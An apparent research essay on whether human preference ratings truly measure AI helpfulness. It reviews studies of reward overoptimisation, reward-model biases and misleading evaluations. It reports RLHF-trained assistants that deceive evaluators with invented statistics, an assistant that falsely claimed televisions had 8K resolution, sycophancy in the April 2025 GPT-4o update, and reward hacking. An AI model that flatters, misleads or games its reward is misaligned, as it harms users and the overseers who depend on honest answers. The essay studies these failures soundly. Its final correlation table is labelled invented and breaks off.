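In this example, the winning answer is still better than average, and choosing from more answers would improve it further. Quality falls only if making an answer more appealing also makes it worse, as when praise replaces a correction. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) also splits the reward into a true part and a spurious one, and constructs a case in which RLHF lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive in the training data.

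Researchers have seen such a fall in experiments. A 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, summarised in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), found that as training moved a model further from its starting point, the true reward rose at first, roughly with the square root of the distance, and then declined. To test how much additional labels help, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest true reward grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only about 40% over that 500-fold range. The pattern was much the same when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

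In both experiments, the researchers used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. The results therefore show how far a smaller reward model departs from the labels, but not how well the labels measure helpfulness. Training a reward model on more labels brings its scores closer to the raters' judgments, including any bias the raters share toward charming answers.

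Developers can also collect new labels on the trained assistant's answers and retrain the reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last.

### From labels to a reward model

Validity can already suffer when a reward model learns from the labels. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* with counterfactual pairs, two versions of an answer that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. A language model rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more sycophantic or vaguer. In the jargon version of an answer about exercise, healthy blood pressure became "hemodynamic homeostasis". The model then rewrote that version back into plain form, so that both texts in the pair were rewrites. People compared 100 pairs for each feature,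 and the majority of three judgements decided each pair.

On average, people were slightly less likely to choose an option that had more of a feature (correlation −0.12), while a reward model was more likely to choose it (+0.36). The two disagreed in 39.4% of cases.

That last figure is weaker evidence against the reward models than it seems, because Bansal and colleagues found that individual raters often disagree with the majority too. Another human might have disagreed with these majorities almost as often. But random disagreement doesn't explain the results on vagueness and jargon well, since the reward models did worse than chance there, disagreeing with people more than half the time. With only 100 pairs per feature, each of these percentages has a margin of error of about ten points.

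Reward models can learn to favour jargon even when it doesn't reflect expertise. In a sample of their training data, when only one answer in a pair contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. Those raters may have been rewarding only expertise, since technical terms often appear in answers that show a good knowledge of the subject. In the counterfactual pairs, the jargon came without extra expertise, and people liked it less, but the reward models still favoured it. Labels from ordinary answers had given the models little information about whether the jargon or the expertise mattered.

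The other features don't all fit this pattern. People and reward models both strongly preferred lists. The reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, though frequently in different pairs. Commercial language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaces raters with such judges could therefore add a preference for flattery that the human labels didn't contain.

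The rewriting sometimes added information as well as padding. In the paper's own example, the longer answer adds details such as how many minutes a day to exercise, so some of the disagreement may be about content.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to repair the reward models. They added an unwanted feature to the rejected answer in some training pairs, which taught the reward models to score that feature lower. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had already chosen lists about as often as people did, so training them to score lists lower overcorrected. Scores on a standard benchmark barely changed, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed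 both the improvements and the damage.

A correction can also work on its target and move the problem somewhere else. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small assistant with a penalty on length:

new reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They compared no penalty (λ = 0) with penalties of 4 and 8. As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The assistant's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less informative. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the assistant was more confident in the correct one 72% of the time without the penalty, but only 65% with the strongest penalty.

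Training with a length penalty made the assistant slightly more confident and much less accurate. Training without the penalty changed neither, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedges because they add words and reward models already score hedged answers lower. It is less clear that the assistant gave more wrong answers because it had become more confident. Confidence rose only slightly, and short answers may simply give a small model too few words to work out the right answer. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly.

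They also prove, more generally, that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that replaces one bias with another, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on which answers become more common in training, which depends partly on the starting model. The remedy is to train an assistant with the corrected reward, or at least use the reward to select answers, and then measure the results. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together, along with correctness. They reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that reported enough to rule out such a substitution.

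The same gap affects Fein and colleagues' proposed correction for hedging, because they checked its overall accuracy on a fixed set of answers. When Lamparth and colleagues applied the same technique to length and used the corrected rewards to select answers, the results improved with four of five reward models and got worse with the fifth.

### From a reward model to an assistant

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the most widely discussed experiment on the final step, from a reward model to an assistant. The experiment tested whether RLHF makes an assistant more accurate or only more convincing.

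In the first task, the assistant read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers ran this task with two reward models, one trained on Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. In the second task, the assistant wrote programs and earned a reward if a program passed the problem's two easiest tests. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

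Human evaluators then judged 250 outputs per task from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes per question and ten per program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
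| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. After training, the assistant defended wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators probably weren't careless, because they used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

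Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the question task. The code cut each story short before the assistant read it. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to settle the question, so the assistant usually had no way to find the right answer. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could not recognise a right answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the assistant ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

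They then gave the full story to both models, switched to a newer assistant that could read long texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

They also ran a version that kept the new assistant and instructions but withheld the full story again. Accuracy went back to little better than guessing, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, as it had in the original experiment. Withholding the story therefore explains why the assistant failed to become more accurate, but the older model or its instructions may have contributed to the original trade-off between reward and accuracy.

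Chandna and colleagues' critique leaves a good deal untested. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the wrong answers that the repaired assistant still gives would fool people more easily. They did not retrain with the other reward model for questions, although it lacked the same information. They also did not rerun the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. A strict limit on program length may also have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

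Wen and colleagues said the missing information was part of the design, because real raters often can't check a long source. That is true of some labelling jobs. But the paper presented its method as standard and didn't mention the cuts. A competent developer also wouldn't want an assistant to answer questions about a story it hasn't read.

The question experiment is still informative about a narrower case, where neither the reward model nor the assistant can tell what is true. Training can then make answers more persuasive but hardly more accurate. It may make them much more accurate when both models can read the evidence. How much validity the labels lose in training depends on what the people and models involved can check.

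The programming result is harder to dismiss, though its reward was a substitute for human labels. Passing the two easy tests correlated at 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, nearly as well as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The verdicts correlated at only 0.49 with whether a program was correct. A reward can therefore predict an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator's verdict does, and training on it can still raise approval far more than correctness.

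### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user mockingly asked about opening a soggy cereal café, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

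OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the company used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

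OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, and the automatic evaluations looked good. In A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different groups of users, people seemed to like the new model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report from interviews with employees that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that the model felt off and was too eager to validate people. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update based on the favorable test results.

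Thumbs-up ratings, A/B preferences and daily return visits all pointed the same way, but their agreement is weak evidence of convergent validity because all three depend on whether users enjoy the conversation. A flattering model could do well on each of them without helping anyone. The tone team compared the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written principles, and this was the only check that revealed the problem. OpenAI now says it will block a release over such behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

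The incident is weaker evidence about the thumbs-up reward in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the investigating teams concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither account includes a version of the update trained without the new reward, which would show how much of the flattery the reward caused.

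The problem also predated this update. OpenAI reverted to the March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic.

The most vocal users complained within days, so approval in a brief test was a poor predictor even of the wider public's approval. Other users became attached to GPT-4o. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced it would retire the model in February 2026, some users protested, in part because they found its successor cold. By then only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, so the protesters were probably not typical.

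The lesson doesn't apply directly to paid annotation. ChatGPT users rate replies to their own messages, whereas paid annotators may judge flattery aimed at a stranger, and their guidelines can tell them to mark it down. Chandna and colleagues make the same distinction. They accept that training on user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, but doubt that existing experiments show how often training on annotator feedback does.

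Annotators have weaknesses too, and instructions don't remove all of them. The labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data came from crowdworkers and still tended to favour responses that agreed with the user. OpenAI hasn't said whether the main reward signal that had restrained GPT-4o relied on annotators, AI judges or both. A developer could measure how much the source of the labels matters by training one copy of a model on users' ratings and another on annotators' labels for the same conversations, then comparing how often each endorses a user's mistake.

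## Whether approval predicts real benefit to the user

In OpenAI's tests of its April 2025 update, users liked the new model and came back to it, but researchers can't tell from those results whether its advice helped them. To find out, they need to measure outcomes such as time saved, a purchase that meets the buyer's needs or better health a month later, and check whether the answers or assistants that people rate highly also leave them better off. Cheng and colleagues found one case where they may not, since people gave higher ratings to advice that made them less willing to apologise.

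### Single answers and whole assistants

Ratings can predict benefit for single answers but not for whole assistants, or the other way round. Suppose that

rating = benefit + manner + noise

where manner is a bonus that an assistant earns on every answer by being charming, and noise varies from one rating to the next. Assistant A's answers are worth 3.0 points on average and assistant B's are worth 3.3, but A's charm adds 0.5 to each of its ratings. When people compare two answers from A, both get the bonus, so people tend to choose the more useful one. When they compare A with B over thousands of votes, the noise averages out and A wins by 3.5 to 3.3, although B is more useful. If the two assistants were equally charming, even very noisy ratings would eventually rank them correctly.

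Training relies mostly on comparisons between single answers, while leaderboards and A/B tests compare whole assistants. Most studies that measure benefit also compare whole assistants, because later outcomes are hard to trace to a single answer.

### Programmers' preferences and the time they saved

Mistakes in code show up quickly, so programmers should be good judges of whether AI helps them. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues tested this in *The RealHumanEval* (2024), using models that are now old. They gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to solve short coding tasks. Some worked without AI, and the others each used one model, either as autocomplete or in a chat window.

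The researchers recorded how often programmers accepted suggestions or copied code from the chat, and asked them afterwards how helpful the model was. They measured benefit by how long each task took, which averaged 400 seconds without AI.

| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Chat answers copied | Helpfulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |
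| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds less | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds more | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |

CodeLlama-34b saved programmers nearly as much time as GPT-3.5, but they liked it least. They complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code and that its chat answers were slow, taking about 10 seconds compared with 5 for the others.

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance, but three models are too few to establish that. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure, so the preferences ranked two of the three pairs of models correctly. They wrongly ranked CodeLlama-7b above CodeLlama-34b, but the gap in acceptance between those two could easily be chance (p = 0.19). The evidence for a difference in time is stronger, at least in chat, where programmers using the larger CodeLlama model were 22.8% faster than those using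 the smaller one.

The comparison between chat and autocomplete tools is more convincing. Programmers rated chat as significantly more helpful, but they performed about equally well with either.

For single suggestions, whether programmers kept a suggestion was more informative than whether they accepted it. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted, then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code up to a minute later. Those from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b remained more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, and the first two models also saved programmers more time.

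### How much time developers think AI saves them

A programmer can see how long a task took with AI but not how long it would have taken without it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) compared developers' estimates of how AI affected their task times with the measured effect. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own software projects, and the researchers randomly chose the tasks on which the developers could use AI.

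Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The developers supplied both figures, reporting the time spent on each task as they finished it and estimating the overall effect of AI at the end of the study. They evidently misjudged that effect, even though they had recorded the times used to measure it. They may also have found the work less tiring with AI, which would be a real benefit that the times don't measure.

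The estimate of the slowdown is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Lijo (2026) reanalysed the data in *Counting the Bandages* and got a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how the average is calculated. The share of tasks on which AI helped could be anywhere from 3% to 82%. The range is this wide because the developers did each task only once, either with or without AI, so the time saved on any single task can't be observed. A trial like this can show that an assistant slows people down on average, but not which of its answers were useful.

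Time is also an incomplete measure of benefit, since a developer can save time by not checking the work. Lijo proposes counting the errors that remain and calculating how costly an error would have to be to cancel out the time saved:

break-even cost = minutes saved per task / extra errors per task

If an assistant saves 18 minutes per task but leaves three extra errors per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if an average error takes less than ten hours to deal with (18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes). A developer who approves a faulty program, as many of Wen and colleagues' evaluators did, may think the assistant has saved time until the errors have to be dealt with.

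These results apply to the tools of early 2025. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026), the research organisation behind the trial, found signs that AI had started to save time. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newly recruited developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

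The true savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. This made it harder to check whether their enthusiasm was accurate, because the tasks on which they expected AI to help most were missing from the data. METR considers it likely that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much.

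Kwa (2026) reaches a higher figure, estimating from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produced that coding agents had more than doubled its researchers' output. This modelled estimate assumes that the code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. The 2025 trial is therefore poor evidence that AI slows developers down today, but it still shows how badly people can misjudge whether a tool has helped them.

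### Ratings before and after the outcome

A rating given at the end of a conversation often depends on a prediction. Someone who has just received advice about which television to buy rates how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and the assistant has shaped that expectation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when developers train a model on such ratings, and whether it helps to delay the rating until the outcome is known.

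In the researchers' main setting, a shopper needs a product with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. The assistant can see the specifications of three products, but the shopper has to ask about them. A language model played the shopper and compared pairs of conversations. In one version of the training, it judged them immediately. In the other, which the researchers call hindsight simulation, it first learned whether the product it had chosen met the requirement.

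They scored the true benefit to the shopper, which they call utility, as follows:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature
- for buying a suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

A shopper who paid $1,000 when a suitable television was available for $800 would score 0.8. As training on immediate judgements continued, the simulated shoppers became more satisfied while their average utility fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight training, both satisfaction and utility rose.

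Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two trained assistants. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement and could return it. Everyone then gave a second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
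| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The assistant trained on immediate judgements scored only 0.05 higher on immediate ratings, which is well within the margin of error for groups of about 100. A developer looking only at those ratings would have judged the two assistants equally good, even though one of them left shoppers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

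Immediate ratings correlated significantly with utility among people who used the assistant trained with hindsight (p = 0.0005), but not among people who used the other assistant (p = 0.47). This makes sense if the first assistant was mostly truthful, because its users would then be pleased when it found them a suitable product, while users of the other could be equally pleased with a false claim. The validity of a rating can therefore depend on which assistant people are rating, even when the question and the task stay the same.

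The experiment's design made it possible for an early rating to fail to predict benefit. Shoppers couldn't check the specifications, and they gave the second rating just after learning the fact that largely determined their utility. Nobody spent their own money on a television. A language model also provided the feedback used in training, so the study doesn't show how much training on human ratings would have increased the assistant's tendency to lie.

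Hindsight simulation still has an advantage even when its predictions are imperfect. If the simulated outcome doesn't draw on what the assistant said, a false claim about 8K resolution can't make that outcome look better. The assistant may learn from some wrong predictions, but it has no incentive to make them more favorable.

Researchers have studied a similar question in universities by comparing students' ratings of their lecturers with exam results in courses where several lecturers teach separate groups for the same exam. In 1981 Peter Cohen averaged such studies and found a correlation of 0.43 between ratings and achievement. In 2017 Bob Uttl and colleagues concluded that small studies had inflated the figure and that there was almost no relationship. The answer may also depend on when researchers measure learning. In 2010 Scott Carrell and James West studied the US Air Force Academy,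 which assigns students to lecturers at random. Students of highly rated lecturers tended to do better in the current course but worse in the more advanced courses that followed.

### Thumbs-up ratings in real conversations

Experiments can measure outcomes, but their participants rarely have much at stake. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked instead at real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using AI classifiers to find those that could disempower the user in one of three ways. The conversation might distort the user's beliefs, as when Claude confirms that a family is secretly plotting against them. The user might let Claude make their moral judgements, such as whether a partner is a bad person. Or the user might hand over personal decisions and actions, such as by asking Claude to write every message to someone they are dating.

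A conversation can have the potential to harm a user without actually harming them. The researchers compare this to seeing a doctor, who could do damage by controlling a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient knows about an illness, though most patients are better off for the visit. Severe potential for harm was also rare. In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common severe form, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076%.

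The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

They also looked for signs that the potential had become real. Some users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, for example by ending relationships or cancelling subscriptions. Most of these users still held the beliefs, and their conversations, too, received an above-average share of thumbs-up. Other users had sent messages Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Conversations in which users had acted or made judgements against their own values received a much lower share of thumbs-up than average.

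Users therefore seem to rate an assistant lower for harm they have noticed. But the method makes this pattern likely, because the classifiers often identified such cases by finding users who expressed regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to press thumbs-up. A user who sent the message and lost a friend a week later might never have returned to report it.

Few users rate their conversations, and those who do may differ from the rest. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so it can't show whether the user would have preferred a more careful answer to any one message. Someone who asks for a text to send to a date may give a thumbs-up because the text was well written.

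The preference for these conversations didn't clearly carry over into Anthropic's training signal either. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 requests designed to invite disempowering answers and had Claude answer each one 32 times. They then picked the best answers using a preference model (also called a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This didn't change the share of disempowering answers much, so the preference model didn't strongly reward the problem, but it didn't correct it either.

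### Personal advice and wellbeing

People may follow advice because they trust it, whether or not it helps. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,302 people in the UK talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Participants rated the conversation immediately afterwards and reported on their wellbeing two to three weeks later.

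By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Even among people with the most serious problems, 62% said they had. Yet their wellbeing was no better than that of people who had talked about hobbies. In the short term it was slightly worse, perhaps because thinking about a problem is less pleasant than talking about a hobby.

Following advice was a loose measure, since 59.5% of the hobby group also said they had followed the assistant's advice. General wellbeing is also a demanding test of a single conversation, because someone may get useful advice about a job application and feel no happier three weeks later. The trial provides no evidence that willingness to act on AI advice indicates a lasting gain in wellbeing, but it doesn't show that the advice was bad.

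High ratings may not even mean that the advice changed a decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with an AI model, some discussed it with another person, and some got no advice. People rated the quality of the AI's advice much higher than that of human advice, by 0.89 standard deviations. But the differences in average donations weren't statistically significant: £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice.

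There is no correct amount to give, so the donations measure how much the advice influenced people, not whether it benefited them. The AI also affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and people who are told their plan is fine have little reason to change it. Participants may still have valued the facts the AI gave them about the charity.

Over longer periods, what people like can change while the benefit stays at zero. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a language model's activations to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). In one trial, 2,028 people each talked with one version every weekday for four weeks and rated it after each conversation.

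In the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A developer who collected ratings only on the first day would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the warm versions a month later. The conversations did not detectably improve emotional or social health, although people became more attached to the warmer versions and sadder to leave them.

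Repeated use can also change ratings of usefulness. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people through five days of relationship advice from an AI. Their ratings of its usefulness and competence depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. A developer who compares a new user's rating of one assistant with a regular user's rating of another could therefore misjudge which is better.

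Continued use is another common sign of approval. *Living with AI Companions*, a 2026 study, surveyed users twice and found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower wellbeing. Less human contact explained part of this link. But the researchers didn't assign people to use companions, so loneliness could have led people both to keep using one and to feel worse.

### Where approval and benefit agree

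Ratings sometimes agree with outcomes, particularly when people rate something specific. *Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs* (2025) compared a chatbot for sleep problems with a simpler system. People rated the chatbot's advice as more relevant to their needs (median 3.81 versus 3.34) and followed more of its recommendations (median 48% versus 37%). Following the advice is a step towards benefit, but it doesn't establish that people slept better.

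In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 77.7% of participants followed GPT-4o's advice when the model had information about them, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. Two to three weeks later, people who had received personalised advice also reported higher wellbeing than those who had received general advice, although advice as a whole did no more for wellbeing than a chat about hobbies.

Asking people whether an assistant was helpful may also avoid some of the errors that come from asking whether they liked it. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants found the warmer versions more engaging and likeable, but not more helpful (a difference of 0.22 points out of 100), and the helpfulness ratings didn't fade as the novelty wore off. The warmer versions didn't improve people's health either, so the helpfulness ratings were a better guide to benefit than the likeability ratings.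 Participants could evidently tell the two qualities apart, which is some evidence of discriminant validity. But a rating can more easily agree with an outcome when neither changes, so the trial would be stronger evidence if one version had helped people and they had rated it as more helpful.

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that short conversations with a chatbot improved people's wellbeing at the time. If the aim is to briefly improve someone's mood, their own report straight afterwards is a very good measure of success, so approval and benefit are nearly the same thing.

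A longer trial, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), gave students at several institutions a wellbeing app called Flourish. Their sense of belonging improved over time, while the control group's stayed about the same. The analysis included everyone assigned to the app, even those who hardly used it. People who enjoy an app tend to keep using it, so comparing enthusiastic users with everyone else could show a benefit that the app hadn't caused.

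These cases suggest that people judge benefit best when they can observe it before rating. A tired person knows whether advice about bedtimes fits their working hours, and a shopper who has checked the television knows whether it has 8K resolution. But observing the result isn't always enough. The developers who used AI in early 2025 knew when they had finished each task, but still misjudged whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down, because they had to guess how long the same task would have taken without it. Similarly, a user who follows an assistant's advice and then recovers from a cold can't easily tell whether the advice helped, since most colds go away anyway.

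## How to design a study that validates preference labels

Suppose a company has two assistants, A and B, and crowd raters usually prefer A's answers to questions about back pain. The company wants to tell customers that A gives more helpful advice. To test that claim, researchers have to find out whether people with back pain do better after talking to A than after talking to B.

Few developers are this careful even with their benchmarks, the standard tests for scoring AI models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the benchmark papers gave evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

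### Defining helpfulness and choosing an outcome

About 78% of those papers defined the quality they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of qualities with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness. Bean and colleagues recommend that researchers define the quality precisely, state what the definition excludes and measure each part of the quality separately.

For the back pain study, researchers could define an answer as helpful to the extent that it leaves a person better able to do the everyday things they want to do than they would have been without it. Under this definition, a rater can love an unhelpful answer. The definition also excludes comfort, although a frightened person may gain a lot from reassurance. The researchers could measure worry separately to detect whether an assistant calmed people without helping them do more.

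The researchers also need to choose an outcome and when to measure it. They could ask people to rate how much the pain limits their daily life, on a scale from 0 to 10, at the start and again after four weeks. Two days would be too soon for exercises to work. After six months, many people would have recovered or seen a doctor, so any effect of the assistant would be hard to detect. Even at four weeks, some people will have improved on their own, so the study needs a group that doesn't use the assistant.

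*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) compared quality scores for sales conversations with whether the customer bought something. Two of the rated qualities had moderate to large associations with sales, but memory for the conversation had none, so including it made the overall score a worse predictor of sales. The back pain researchers should likewise check each quality against the outcome separately. They should also avoid an outcome like sales, which is easy to record but measures benefit to the seller rather than helpfulness.

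### Testing what sways the crowd

For each message in the crowd part of the study, raters see answers from A and B and choose the more helpful one. A few days later, the researchers show them one pair in ten again, with the order reversed for half of the repeats. If raters change their choices only when the order is reversed, position is the likely cause. If they change them about as often whether or not it is reversed, they had weak preferences or weren't paying attention.

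The researchers also need counterfactual pairs. A physiotherapist writes one sound answer, which tells the person to keep moving, suggests daily walks and warns them to get urgent help if they go numb between the legs. The researchers then change one feature at a time:

- **Length:** They add sentences that repeat the advice in other words.
- **Confidence:** They add or remove phrases such as "I'm not certain, but". They do the same to some wrong answers, because a hedge on a wrong answer is useful.
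- **Agreement:** They leave the answer alone and change the user's message. In one version the user expects to need bed rest, and in the other they expect to keep moving. The same advice contradicts the first user and agrees with the second.

A second physiotherapist, who doesn't know the study's purpose, checks that each version contains the same advice. Automatic rewrites can add information along with the padding, as Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewrites sometimes did.

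For comparison, another pair has two answers that are identical except that one omits the warning about numbness. If padding changes 10% of choices and omitting the warning changes 4%, padding affects the labels more than a potentially serious omission does.

### Randomising users and setting the rules in advance

In the main part of the study, the researchers randomly assign people with new back pain to assistant A, assistant B or no assistant. If people chose their own assistant, fitter people might choose A, and the researchers might wrongly attribute their recovery to it. Everyone who talks to an assistant rates it immediately afterwards, and everyone reports back after four weeks.

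Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran a large experiment of this kind, though not about health. They gave each of 1,500 people ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before deciding, participants said which way they were leaning and then chatted with an ordinary assistant, a more sycophantic one, or neither. They also rated any chat they had and said whether they wanted to use the same assistant again, knowing that their answer might count.

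On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary assistant improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chat. Across all tasks, it also moved people away from their initial leaning, even though it gave more arguments for that leaning than against it. The version that people found less useful and less enjoyable, the more sycophantic one, also changed their leanings less. For many of the tasks, though, nobody can say which choice was better.

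Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected the assistant to push people further towards their first leaning, the opposite of what happened. Because experts can be this wrong, researchers should publish their predictions and decision rules before collecting data. Otherwise, they may explain any result as support for their view.

For the back pain study, suppose people would consider an extra half-point improvement worthwhile. The company's claim would count as wrong if the 95% confidence interval for A's advantage over B lay entirely below 0.5. An interval from −0.3 to 0.4 would count against the claim, while one from −0.1 to 0.6 would not settle it. Without a threshold like this, a company could treat a study too small to detect a problem as evidence that there was none.

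*What Users Cannot See* used such a threshold for ratings of emotional support. The researchers asked a model to reply to distressed Reddit users as a friend or as a therapist. In a larger set of replies, the friend had endorsed the user's view of events more often, while the therapist had more often offered another way to see them. The researchers decided in advance to treat the two as equally helpful if their ratings differed by less than half a point on a scale from 0 to 4. The friend scored 0.10 higher, with a 90% interval from −0.08 to 0.27, so the ratings barely reflected the difference in behaviour.

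### A worked multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of all the correlations between several qualities, each measured in several ways. For each conversation with assistant A, crowd raters score helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness from 1 to 5, and physiotherapists score the same qualities using a detailed rubric. The third method uses outcomes. It measures helpfulness by the person's improvement after four weeks, accuracy by whether a later examination confirmed what the assistant said about the cause, and harmlessness by whether the person avoided setbacks that better advice would have prevented.

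The numbers below are invented. C stands for crowd, E for expert and O for outcome. Reliabilities are in parentheses, and correlations between two measures of the same quality are in bold.

| | C help | C accuracy | C harmless | E help | E accuracy | E harmless | O help | O accuracy | O harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C help | (0.73) | | | | | | | | |
| C accuracy | 0.69 | (0.73) | | | | | | | |
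| C harmless | 0.67 | 0.68 | (0.73) | | | | | | |
| E help | **0.24** | 0.12 | 0.07 | (0.73) | | | | | |
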